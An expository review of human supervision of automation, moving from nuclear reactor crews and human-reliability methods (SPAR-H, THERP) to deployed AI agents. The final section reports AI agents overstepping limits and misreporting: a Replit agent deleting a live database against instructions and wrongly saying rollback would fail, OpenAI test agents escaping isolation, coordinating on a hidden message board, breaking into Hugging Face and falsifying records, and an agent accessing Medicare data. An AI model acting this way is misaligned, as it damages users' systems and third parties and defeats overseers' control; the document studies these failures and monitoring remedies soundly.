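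Pilots also read back the instructions they receive from air traffic controllers. Kim Cardosi analysed recordings from American control centres in 1993 and found that fewer than 1 per cent of messages led to a communication error. Without a comparison group, the study doesn't show how many errors the read-backs prevented.

The routine can only protect information that somebody passes on. It would not have helped the crew whose shift supervisor kept quiet about the burst tank, and it does little about a wrong order that the operator repeats perfectly. Some supervisors in the study by Roth and colleagues addressed these problems by summing up the situation from time to time, asking whether anyone disagreed, and describing the next few steps before starting them.

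Studying errors in single steps takes far more participants than licensed crews can provide, so the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility began with university students. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, report experiments in which students acted as reactor operators on a simplified simulator. Their tasks were to check an instrument once, operate a control, and watch an instrument to detect a change. Detecting changes was the hardest task and produced the highest workload, whether the students used a desktop computer or touchscreens and whichever operator role they played.

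This fits what laboratory experiments have found about monitoring. It also suggests that the hardest part of a procedure may be an instruction to keep watching something while the crew does other steps. But the students knew nothing about reactors, so the researchers gave them only tasks they could do by following rules. The results therefore cannot show how well anyone would notice that a rule was wrong.

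The NRC later ran a similar test with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. A member of the research team who had also been a licensed operator played the supervisor, so that every participant had much the same experience. The agency regards the results as supporting its work with students. This control also meant that participants could not persuade the supervisor to take a different course, as the better crews did in 1994.

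### Paper, computerised and automated procedures

A computerised procedure can show the relevant readings beside each step and track unfinished steps. Sharolyn Converse tested one such system for the NRC in 1995, with eight pairs of licensed operators on a small-scale simulator. In simulated accidents, they made half as many errors with the computer as with paper, but took longer to start the procedure. In normal operation, errors and time did not differ, and the operators did not consistently rate either version as more work.

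Halving the errors is a large benefit, though eight pairs are too few to measure it precisely. The half-minute delay is unimportant when a crew has an hour to cool the plant, but it matters when a steam generator can boil dry in five minutes.

The computer can also carry out the steps itself. In the Halden experiment with a stuck valve, having it carry out more of the steps improved the awareness score but also led operators to report more difficulty staying in the loop. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two newer experiments with two intermediate degrees of automation. Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator objects.

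Management by exception did not consistently reduce workload, even though it leaves the operator with less to do. In some scenarios people felt more hurried and reported a higher workload, particularly on simpler tasks. One plausible reason is that the computer sets the pace, and an operator who wants to object has to do so before it acts. Responses were faster with more automation only in some situations.

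Overall, the participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two settings. Their prior views of automation predicted how they used and judged it better than the setting did. If this also holds for licensed operators, one crew could check the same system much more than another.

The supervisor using the paper procedure had as long as he needed to see that the radiation check was misworded. A computer managing by consent would have proposed switching to the tube rupture procedure and waited for his answer. Under management by exception, it would have switched unless he objected quickly enough. Computerised procedures are therefore likely to help most when operators lose their place, skip steps or misread values. When a procedure does not fit the accident, the operator needs time and a reason to question what the computer is doing.

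### Monitoring on ordinary shifts

Simulator crews know that something is about to go wrong. In a study published in 2000, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns instead observed how operators monitored two nuclear plants with different control rooms during ordinary shifts.

The researchers found that operators had trouble deciding which of many small changes deserved attention, which is nearly the opposite of Bainbridge's worry about people watching a source where almost nothing happens. Readings fluctuated, equipment was out of service for maintenance, and alarms came on for harmless reasons. A reading could be abnormal in one state of the plant and ordinary in another, so operators needed to know what work was going on that day.

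The operators had found ways to make this easier. They might leave a chart recorder's door open to mark a reading that needed watching, or change an alarm's limit so that it would alert them when a tank reached a certain level. They also got rid of uninformative signals, such as an alarm that kept sounding during maintenance. The control room's original design included none of these methods, and a new control room could easily make them impossible. For example, if a screen always returns to its standard layout, operators can't change it to mark a reading as they did by leaving a recorder door open.

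These observations weaken the comparison between reactor operators and Mackworth's volunteers with their blank dial, but they do not show how often operators miss something, because an observer in the control room may miss it too. The operators' methods also carry risks. If someone moves an alarm limit for one job and nobody mentions it at the handover, the limit may be wrong for the next shift.

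### What training changes

Requalification on a simulator gives licensed operators practice with rare faults and lets instructors identify weak crews before a real accident. But an examination that a crew can pass by following the procedure does not test how the crew would cope when the procedure doesn't fit the situation. The crews that missed the leaking relief valve in 1994 were licensed and in regular training.

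Training in the industry had concentrated on mastering procedures, and Mumaw and colleagues argued that it should also teach operators to diagnose faults and plan responses. They were mainly concerned with severe accidents, in which the core overheats and the instructions are less detailed. They reviewed 19 training techniques and identified five features of good training: trainees have a model of expert performance to aim for, judge their own performance against it, practise the task itself, get enough help at first to do it, and work with instructors who keep the mental workload manageable.

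For the leaking relief valve, such training might show a crew the same fall in pressure several times, sometimes with a leak and sometimes without. Before looking at the instruments, the operators would say how far they expected the pressure to fall from cooling alone. They would then compare their prediction with the reading and with an expert's reasoning. This would let them practise the judgement that the two mistaken crews got wrong. Mumaw and colleagues based their proposal on general research into learning, not on a trial with reactor crews. A fair trial would randomly assign crews to this training or to the same number of hours of ordinary practice, then test both groups on faults that neither had seen.

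Some evidence suggests that what crews learn at their own plant affects how they use a procedure. In the 1994 study, crews at both plants had the caution about degrading conditions. Most crews at the first plant thought they had to wait for a specific limit, while some at the second treated a moderately low pressurizer level as reason enough to consider injection. The difference may come from training, but the two plants also had different procedures and ways of working. Training can also mislead operators, as it did at Robinson, where a simulator exercise had led them to expect emergency injection.

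A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Better operator training probably explains part of the decline, but owners had also replaced unreliable equipment and improved maintenance. Mumaw and colleagues list changes to alarms, emergency procedures, staffing and qualifications in the same period. Because every plant changed so many things within a few years, the national decline does not show how much each change contributed.

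Shutdowns are also a poor measure of emergency training, because they mostly reflect how often something goes wrong in normal operation, while the training is meant to improve what happens afterwards. A better study would compare how crews handled real faults before and after their plant introduced a simulator or new course. Even then, the first owners to buy simulators may also have been the first to replace their pumps and valves, and serious faults are so rare that most plants would contribute very few cases.

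## Estimating the probability of operator error

Plant owners and regulators cannot wait for enough serious faults to measure how well crews handle them. They instead estimate the risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the events that could start an accident, traces what might fail after each one and adds up the chance of core damage. Pumps or valves may fail, or the crew may fail to carry out a required action correctly. Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate a human error probability for each required action.

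These numbers can dominate the result. Suppose a plant loses all feedwater once in 10,000 years of operation. The crew can still cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means pumping water straight in and letting it out through a relief valve. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse put off this step in 1985. If crews fail to start it in time in 1% of cases, this sequence damages the core once in a million years, but if they fail in half of cases, it does so once in 20,000 years with the same equipment.

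### Base values and multipliers in SPAR-H

The NRC uses a method called SPAR-H in several of its regulatory decisions. The analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. The 2005 manual gives a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, and each rating has a multiplier. These are the multipliers for diagnosis while the reactor is at power:

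| Condition | Adverse ratings | Favourable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate means certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; missing 50 | Symptom-based 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
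| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit means certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2 | Good 0.8 |

Suppose a crew has barely enough time to diagnose a fault (10), is under high stress (2) and has a poor procedure (5). The multipliers combine to 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, so the crew would be certain to fail. With slightly worse ratings the "probability" would exceed 1. When three or more conditions are adverse, the manual therefore applies a correction. If N is the base value and M the combined multiplier,

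probability of error = NM / [N(M − 1) + 1].

In this case, the formula gives 1.0 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1/1.99, or about 0.50. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so a multiplier of 100 changes odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 99. The resulting probability cannot exceed 1, however large the multiplier.

If the crew must also carry out an action under the same conditions, the corrected value for the action is about 0.09. The analyst adds the two values to get a total of about 0.59.

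Because the correction applies only when there are at least three adverse conditions, adding a third can lower the estimated probability of error. A crew with barely enough time and little training has two multipliers of 10, so its uncorrected probability of error is 1.0. Adding high stress triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67, although the crew's situation has become worse. Analysts can notice and fix such anomalies, but they are a reason not to rely on the second digit of these estimates.

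The multipliers are also supported by less evidence than their precision suggests. Boring and Blackman, who work on SPAR-H at Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of them to an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Its 1983 handbook, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, relied heavily on expert judgement because there was little data on reactor crews.

### How much a second person helps

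THERP also accounts for dependence, where one error makes another more likely. If one person makes a mistake with probability 0.01, and a checker independently misses it with probability 0.01, the mistake goes uncaught with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the probability without a checker. A checker who tends to go wrong in the same cases as the first person reduces the probability much less.

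THERP has five levels of dependence. Each has a formula for the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed, where N is the second person's ordinary error probability. The last two columns use an error probability of 0.01 for both people.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails, given that the first has | Value | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
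| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

When dependence between the two people is high, the probability that the checker misses an error the first person has made cannot fall below a half, however careful the checker is. Checking therefore halves the error rate at best, and training the checker achieves very little unless it also makes the two people's judgements less alike.

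A checker becomes dependent by learning the first person's answer before working out their own, by using the same instrument or document, or by having learned the same mistaken idea in training. A junior operator's reluctance to contradict a supervisor can have the same effect. At River Bend, the second operator compared the rod movements with a number he had just heard from the man he was checking. Reading the target from the plan himself would have made him more independent. Two AI models reviewing the same output can also be dependent.

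A crew's errors can also be dependent when its members don't influence one another. Suppose one crew in ten has misunderstood a system and fails any task involving it 10 per cent of the time, while the other nine never fail. The average error probability is 0.01. But a crew that has failed once must be the one that misunderstood the system, so its probability of failing a second, similar task is 0.10.

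The formulas are simple, but choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. SPAR-H bases the choice on whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. At Brunswick, about twelve people accepted the altered record of the stretched studs. If the first had erred with probability 0.01 and each of the others had been highly dependent on those before, the formula would give a probability of about 1 in 180,000 that all twelve would accept it. Complete dependence, the adjacent level in the table, would give 1 in 100. One event can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

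### Comparing the predictions with real crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes the first major test of such methods against operating crews. In the Halden simulator, 14 licensed crews from one plant faced a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes produced 14 analyses, covering 15 crew actions in all. Staff scored the crews without knowing the predictions, and the group that reviewed the predictions did so before learning the scores.

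The complex versions produced many failures, so they are the more informative part of the study. A failure here means missing the limit the researchers set for the action, and doesn't imply that the core would have melted.

| Action | Crews that failed | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator without the usual radiation readings | 7 of 14 | Many too low |
| Shut the block valve on a leaking relief valve that the panel shows as closed | All | Many too low |
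| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly after a complex tube rupture | 2 of 14 | Nearly all within the wide range the data allow |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators dry out, with two of three level readings faulty | 7 of 10 | Most above 0.1, but many still too low |
| Start bleed and feed before core damage, after missing the first chance | 0 of 7 | Many too high |

The analysts underestimated the probability of error most for the hardest actions, where underestimating it is most dangerous. Some teams had left diagnosis out of their estimates. One, using a simplified version of THERP, assumed that crews had in effect completed the diagnosis once they entered their symptom-based procedures. It estimated an error probability of 0.025, or 1 in 40, for the leaking relief valve, but every crew failed. The same team included diagnosis when it analysed the loss of feedwater, and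 its predictions improved. By then it had also seen how the crews handled the ruptured tube, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

Other teams described conditions that would hinder the crew but did not account for them in their calculations, and so estimated a low probability of error. Some analyses assigned error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other to actions that differed greatly in difficulty. The NRC suspects that these teams skipped the easy step of comparing their final numbers to see whether the harder actions had higher ones.

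The error in the last row of the table was in the opposite direction. Most teams used THERP's dependence model because they expected a crew that had missed the first chance to start bleed and feed to probably miss the second. All seven crews that missed the first chance took the second. If dependence had been high in THERP's sense, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, and the chance of seven successes would have been below 1 per cent (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). Moderate dependence is compatible with the result, since it would produce seven successes about a third of the time. The plant had changed between the two chances, which gave the crews new information. Questions about whether the same people are in the same room don't capture this, and the NRC concluded that every method needed a much better treatment of dependence.

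No method was best throughout, and none consistently overstated the risk. In this study the simple methods sometimes understated it, which undermines a common practice. Analysts often use a simple method first because they expect it to overstate the risk, and then study in detail only the actions that still look important. An analyst who did this could have dropped a dangerous action at the first stage.

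In two methods, ATHEANA in the United States and MERMOS in France, analysts write accounts of how a crew might go wrong. These accounts often matched what crews actually did. In the complex loss of feedwater, for example, crews were so absorbed in the steps for restoring feedwater that they did not think about the strange steam generator levels, even though the trends were displayed. A plant could use such an account to improve a display or a training exercise. But the probabilities from these methods were not reliably better, because analysts still had to use expert judgement to derive them from the accounts.

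### What fourteen crews cannot show

The study tested high error probabilities much better than low ones. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90 per cent interval for the error probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13. That result would be consistent with a prediction of one failure in 1,000 attempts and also with a prediction of one in 10.

Risk models use many small probabilities of this kind. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail an action less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Fourteen crews would each have to go through the same accident more than 200 times, and would soon have memorized it. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether a method ranked the actions correctly by difficulty than to whether its estimates fell inside the intervals. They judged difficulty partly by watching how crews struggled with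 tasks they eventually completed.

The crews also differed a great deal, though they came from the same plant and used the same procedures. When the radiation readings were missing, half of them failed to isolate the steam generator in time. Most methods estimate the error probability of one typical crew, which may be adequate for an average but does not show how likely the weakest crew is to make an error.

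### Analysts using the same method

When two teams using different methods disagree, the cause could be the methods or the people. A smaller follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, separated the two by giving several teams the same method. Crews worked in the simulator of an American plant, and the analysts could visit the plant to collect information. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies and compares teams that shared a method.

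The teams used the same method but got different results because they expected the crew to face different conditions and chose different ratings. In the worked SPAR-H case above, an analyst who rates time, stress and procedures as normal gets an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, while one who rates all three as adverse gets 0.50. Both have followed the manual, and a reviewer can reproduce either calculation exactly without learning which ratings were right.

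According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the depth of an analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods lack clear guidance. The paper also reports that calculated and experimental results differ by "close to three digits", or nearly a factor of 1,000. A discrepancy that large can obscure most of the differences a risk model is meant to reveal, such as the benefit of buying a new pump.

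The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, responded by developing IDHEAS, which combines features of the older methods and is intended to reduce the variation between analysts. Clearer definitions of the ratings should help, but analysts can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a new method needs the same kind of test against crews' performance.

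### The data now available

Watkins and colleagues list the NRC's main sources of data on operators. The agency uses the experiments at Halden and at its own Human Performance Test Facility, as well as published studies of novices, mostly from outside the nuclear industry. A database called SACADA collects results from the simulator exercises that crews do as part of their training. South Korea's HuREX programme also draws on simulator records.

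Training records are the most promising source of error probabilities for routine tasks because they are so numerous. Suppose a database holds 20,000 instrument readings with 20 errors. The estimated error probability is 0.001, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.0006 to 0.0015, which is far narrower than data from 14 crews could give. But crews in training expect something to go wrong, and an instructor chose the scenarios for teaching. The records also contain far fewer examples of any particular combination of misleading symptoms, bad timing and broken equipment.

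Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, asks whether data can replace the methods entirely. Data could largely do so for frequent, simple tasks, but for a rare accident someone still has to decide which recorded tasks resemble the one in the risk model. That decision requires much of the judgement the data were supposed to remove.

Wrong diagnosis is the hardest error to estimate because its probability depends on the particular symptoms, whereas reading a gauge is much the same task in any accident. For example, a relief valve may leak while its indicator shows it closed. An analyst who realises that the indicator will mislead the crew can apply SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 and get an error probability of 0.5. An analyst who overlooks this gets 0.01, or 0.005 after allowing for symptom-based procedures. The method therefore gives a sensible estimate only if the analyst has already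 noticed the problem. In the 1994 simulator study, some crews were misled in this way even though they had symptom-based procedures in front of them.

Error probabilities are hard to estimate for actions that no procedure covers. SPAR-H can handle a necessary action with no written steps by applying its multiplier of 50 for a missing procedure, which gives an error probability of 0.5 for working out what to do and 0.05 for doing it. A value of 0.5 is little more than a guess, and the multiplier is the same for an easy improvisation and a nearly impossible one. Errors of commission, which are actions the crew takes but should not, are even harder to estimate. One example is cutting back the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. A risk model normally lists what the crew must do, so an analyst can ask how each action might be left undone, but there is no comparable list of everything a crew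 might do wrongly for what seems a good reason. Watkins and colleagues name errors of commission and dependence as important gaps in the data.

New automation hasn't been in use long enough to have its own error rates, and the old ones may not apply. SPAR-H has a rating for displays and controls but none for a computer that carries out the steps itself. There is no obvious multiplier to add, because the effects of more automation in the NRC's experiments varied with the task and with the operator's prior views. The operator's task also changes. An operator who used to open a valve may now have to notice that the computer has opened the wrong one, and the chance of noticing probably depends on how long the computer has gone without a mistake. Neither base value takes that into account. Until there are enough records, analysts should run the risk model with a range of error probabilities for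 such an action, perhaps from 0.01 to 0.5, and check whether the plant is still acceptably safe at the upper end.

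## Records and incident reports from deployed AI agents

Engineers need many records of people supervising a new kind of automation to estimate how often that supervision fails. AI agents generate these records in bulk because the software can log every request, approval and interruption. But developers publish only selected totals, which seldom show whether the supervisor's decisions were right.

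### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs programs. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. The two figures may cover different users or kinds of request, so users may not have become more likely to accept them.

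Many users had already reduced the number of approval requests they saw. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

People also approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of early 2026, says new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. A summary of the same study at jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to be moving from management by consent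 to management by exception.

The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users are still watching, but they may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that part of the change could be people adjusting the product to their taste. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, well past the half hour that Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet process.

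An approval rate is weak evidence of how well people check an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user rejects those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unhelpful. A careless user rejects 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous requests. Both users approved 97 per cent. The rate alone shows only that each user stopped at most 30 dangerous requests.

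Rejection rates are more informative when compared across kinds of request. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission, so they were willing to refuse when asked about the direction of the work. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

To measure directly whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a second AI model judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

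The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is much steeper than the one Mackworth found. But the testers missed about 83 per cent even at the start, so habit and tiredness cannot explain most of the misses. They had nothing to lose in the test environment, and a developer protecting a real project might check more carefully. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default, and it does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment.

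The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5 per cent). Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone.

### Reviewing the finished work

Programmers can also catch mistakes after an agent has finished. They usually submit changes as a pull request, a batch of proposed edits that a colleague can review before it joins the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that required output to double, and output per developer did.

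AI eventually wrote about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

If these figures have the same baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89), but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.11). Reviewers do not seem to have become careless with the pull requests they did review, since AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance. Skipping human review may have done little harm if the company left only trivial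 changes to the automated reviewer.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI software from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For AI-assisted ones, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very prolific contributors.

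The review rate was below 30 per cent for people who operate fleets of agents. But the same group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before programmers used such agents, so agents can explain at most part of the difference between fleet operators and everyone else.

### Deletions at Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

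Lemkin had no chance to refuse the deletion, because his ban on changes was only a written instruction that nothing in the system enforced. At first he had only the agent's word for how bad the damage was, much as the crew at Three Mile Island relied on a misleading valve light. The agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked, which newspapers repeated widely. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is accurate, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

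Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even when the user is not watching.

In a later incident, in December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes this account of the cause.

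In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying that an engineer's misconfigured access settings gave broader permissions than intended. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. It also stressed that the event affected only one service in one region.

Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, whoever gave the command, but an engineer with the same access might not have chosen to delete the environment. The two accounts illustrate Chiou's warning about blame. "User error" places it on the engineer and "AI outage" places it on Kiro, but both leave out whoever was responsible for checking the access settings. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so it wanted a second person involved as well as tighter permissions.

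### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The Replit and AWS incidents each involved one agent taking one quick, destructive action. Over several days in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find security flaws and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

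| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the alarm in July were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
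| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not detect the new message board or the intrusion at Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
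| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and traced the attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's monitoring system used a language model to separate important security signals from routine ones, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not name OpenAI.

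The connection came from a conversation between the two companies. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nine or ten a minute. A person who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 390 hours, or nearly 49 eight-hour shifts, to read them all once.

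Even after the attack was over, METR's investigators could not read the records unaided. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that good methods for overseeing large groups of agents do not yet exist. He added that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as those under investigation.

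The volume of messages does not explain why the earlier warnings failed. By the end of June, one OpenAI team had seen the message board and another group of responders had linked it to the test, but this information did not reach the leaders who handled the July alarm. Similarly, the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals at OpenAI, and the company accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

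OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. The estimate is plausible but slightly generous, because OpenAI improved the software after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the test continue.

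Under a new rule meant to address that problem, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the activity continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. At their average rate in July, the agents would still post about 280 messages in half an hour, so OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown.

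METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the attack, so the evidence for who noticed what comes mostly from OpenAI. Incident reports also do not provide a failure rate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody has published how many similar attempts a person or monitor stopped in time.

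### Late notice of the Medicare breach

The review that followed the Hugging Face attack also found that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The agent had been looking for information on public medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the Australian government at a publicly available address on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

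The government did not discover the breach on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Early information may be wrong, which is some reason to wait, but only the government could fully check its own portal for damage, and it could not start until it knew of the breach. An email to a general address gives the sender no sign that anyone responsible has read it, unlike an order that a control room operator repeats back. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age,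 2026) reports emails and texts showing that some of the later delay was in Canberra.

### Whether agents weaken their own supervision

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes poor supervision likely. A user has to complete a task and act as its safety inspector at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the way the screen presents them may not show what an inspector needs to know, such as why the agent changed course.

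Users respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, users understand the code less well and have more trouble spotting its faults. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, because developers train models on people's responses. If a user carelessly approves a bad action and a developer trains the next model on that approval, that model may be more likely to repeat the action.

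They want developers to add pauses at important moments and build displays that help people regain situation awareness. Employers should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and give them work that keeps their own skills in use.

The figures from Claude Code fit this argument's claim about habitual approval. The testers' poor results early in a session may also support it, since the testers knew little about the project and had little reason to care about it. The evidence that supervisors lose skill is weaker because the colonoscopy studies conflict. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of the feedback loop.

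Developers largely accept that people approve agents' actions too readily. Anthropic argues that software should judge routine actions instead, because its attention does not fade during a long session. The model that reviews actions in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. This should make its judgement more independent than that of a user who has just read a persuasive plan.

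Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using another AI model to grade the harm. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the software missed 17 per cent. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. In the cases it missed, the software usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up some code might seem to authorise overwriting the project's history, but a user who was paying attention would know what the request had meant.

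Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do without requiring anyone to judge each action at the time. Replit's separated databases work this way, and OpenAI has restricted its test agents' network access and isolated them more strongly. But people can set permissions wrongly, as happened at AWS, or widen them for convenience. About 5 per cent of Claude Code users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Restrictions can also have unknown flaws, so they need monitoring too.

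The two sides' remedies are partly compatible. If software handled the routine requests, developers could reserve human approval for a few important decisions. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with such decisions. Mitchell and colleagues would still warn that approving a plan does not check what the agent then does.

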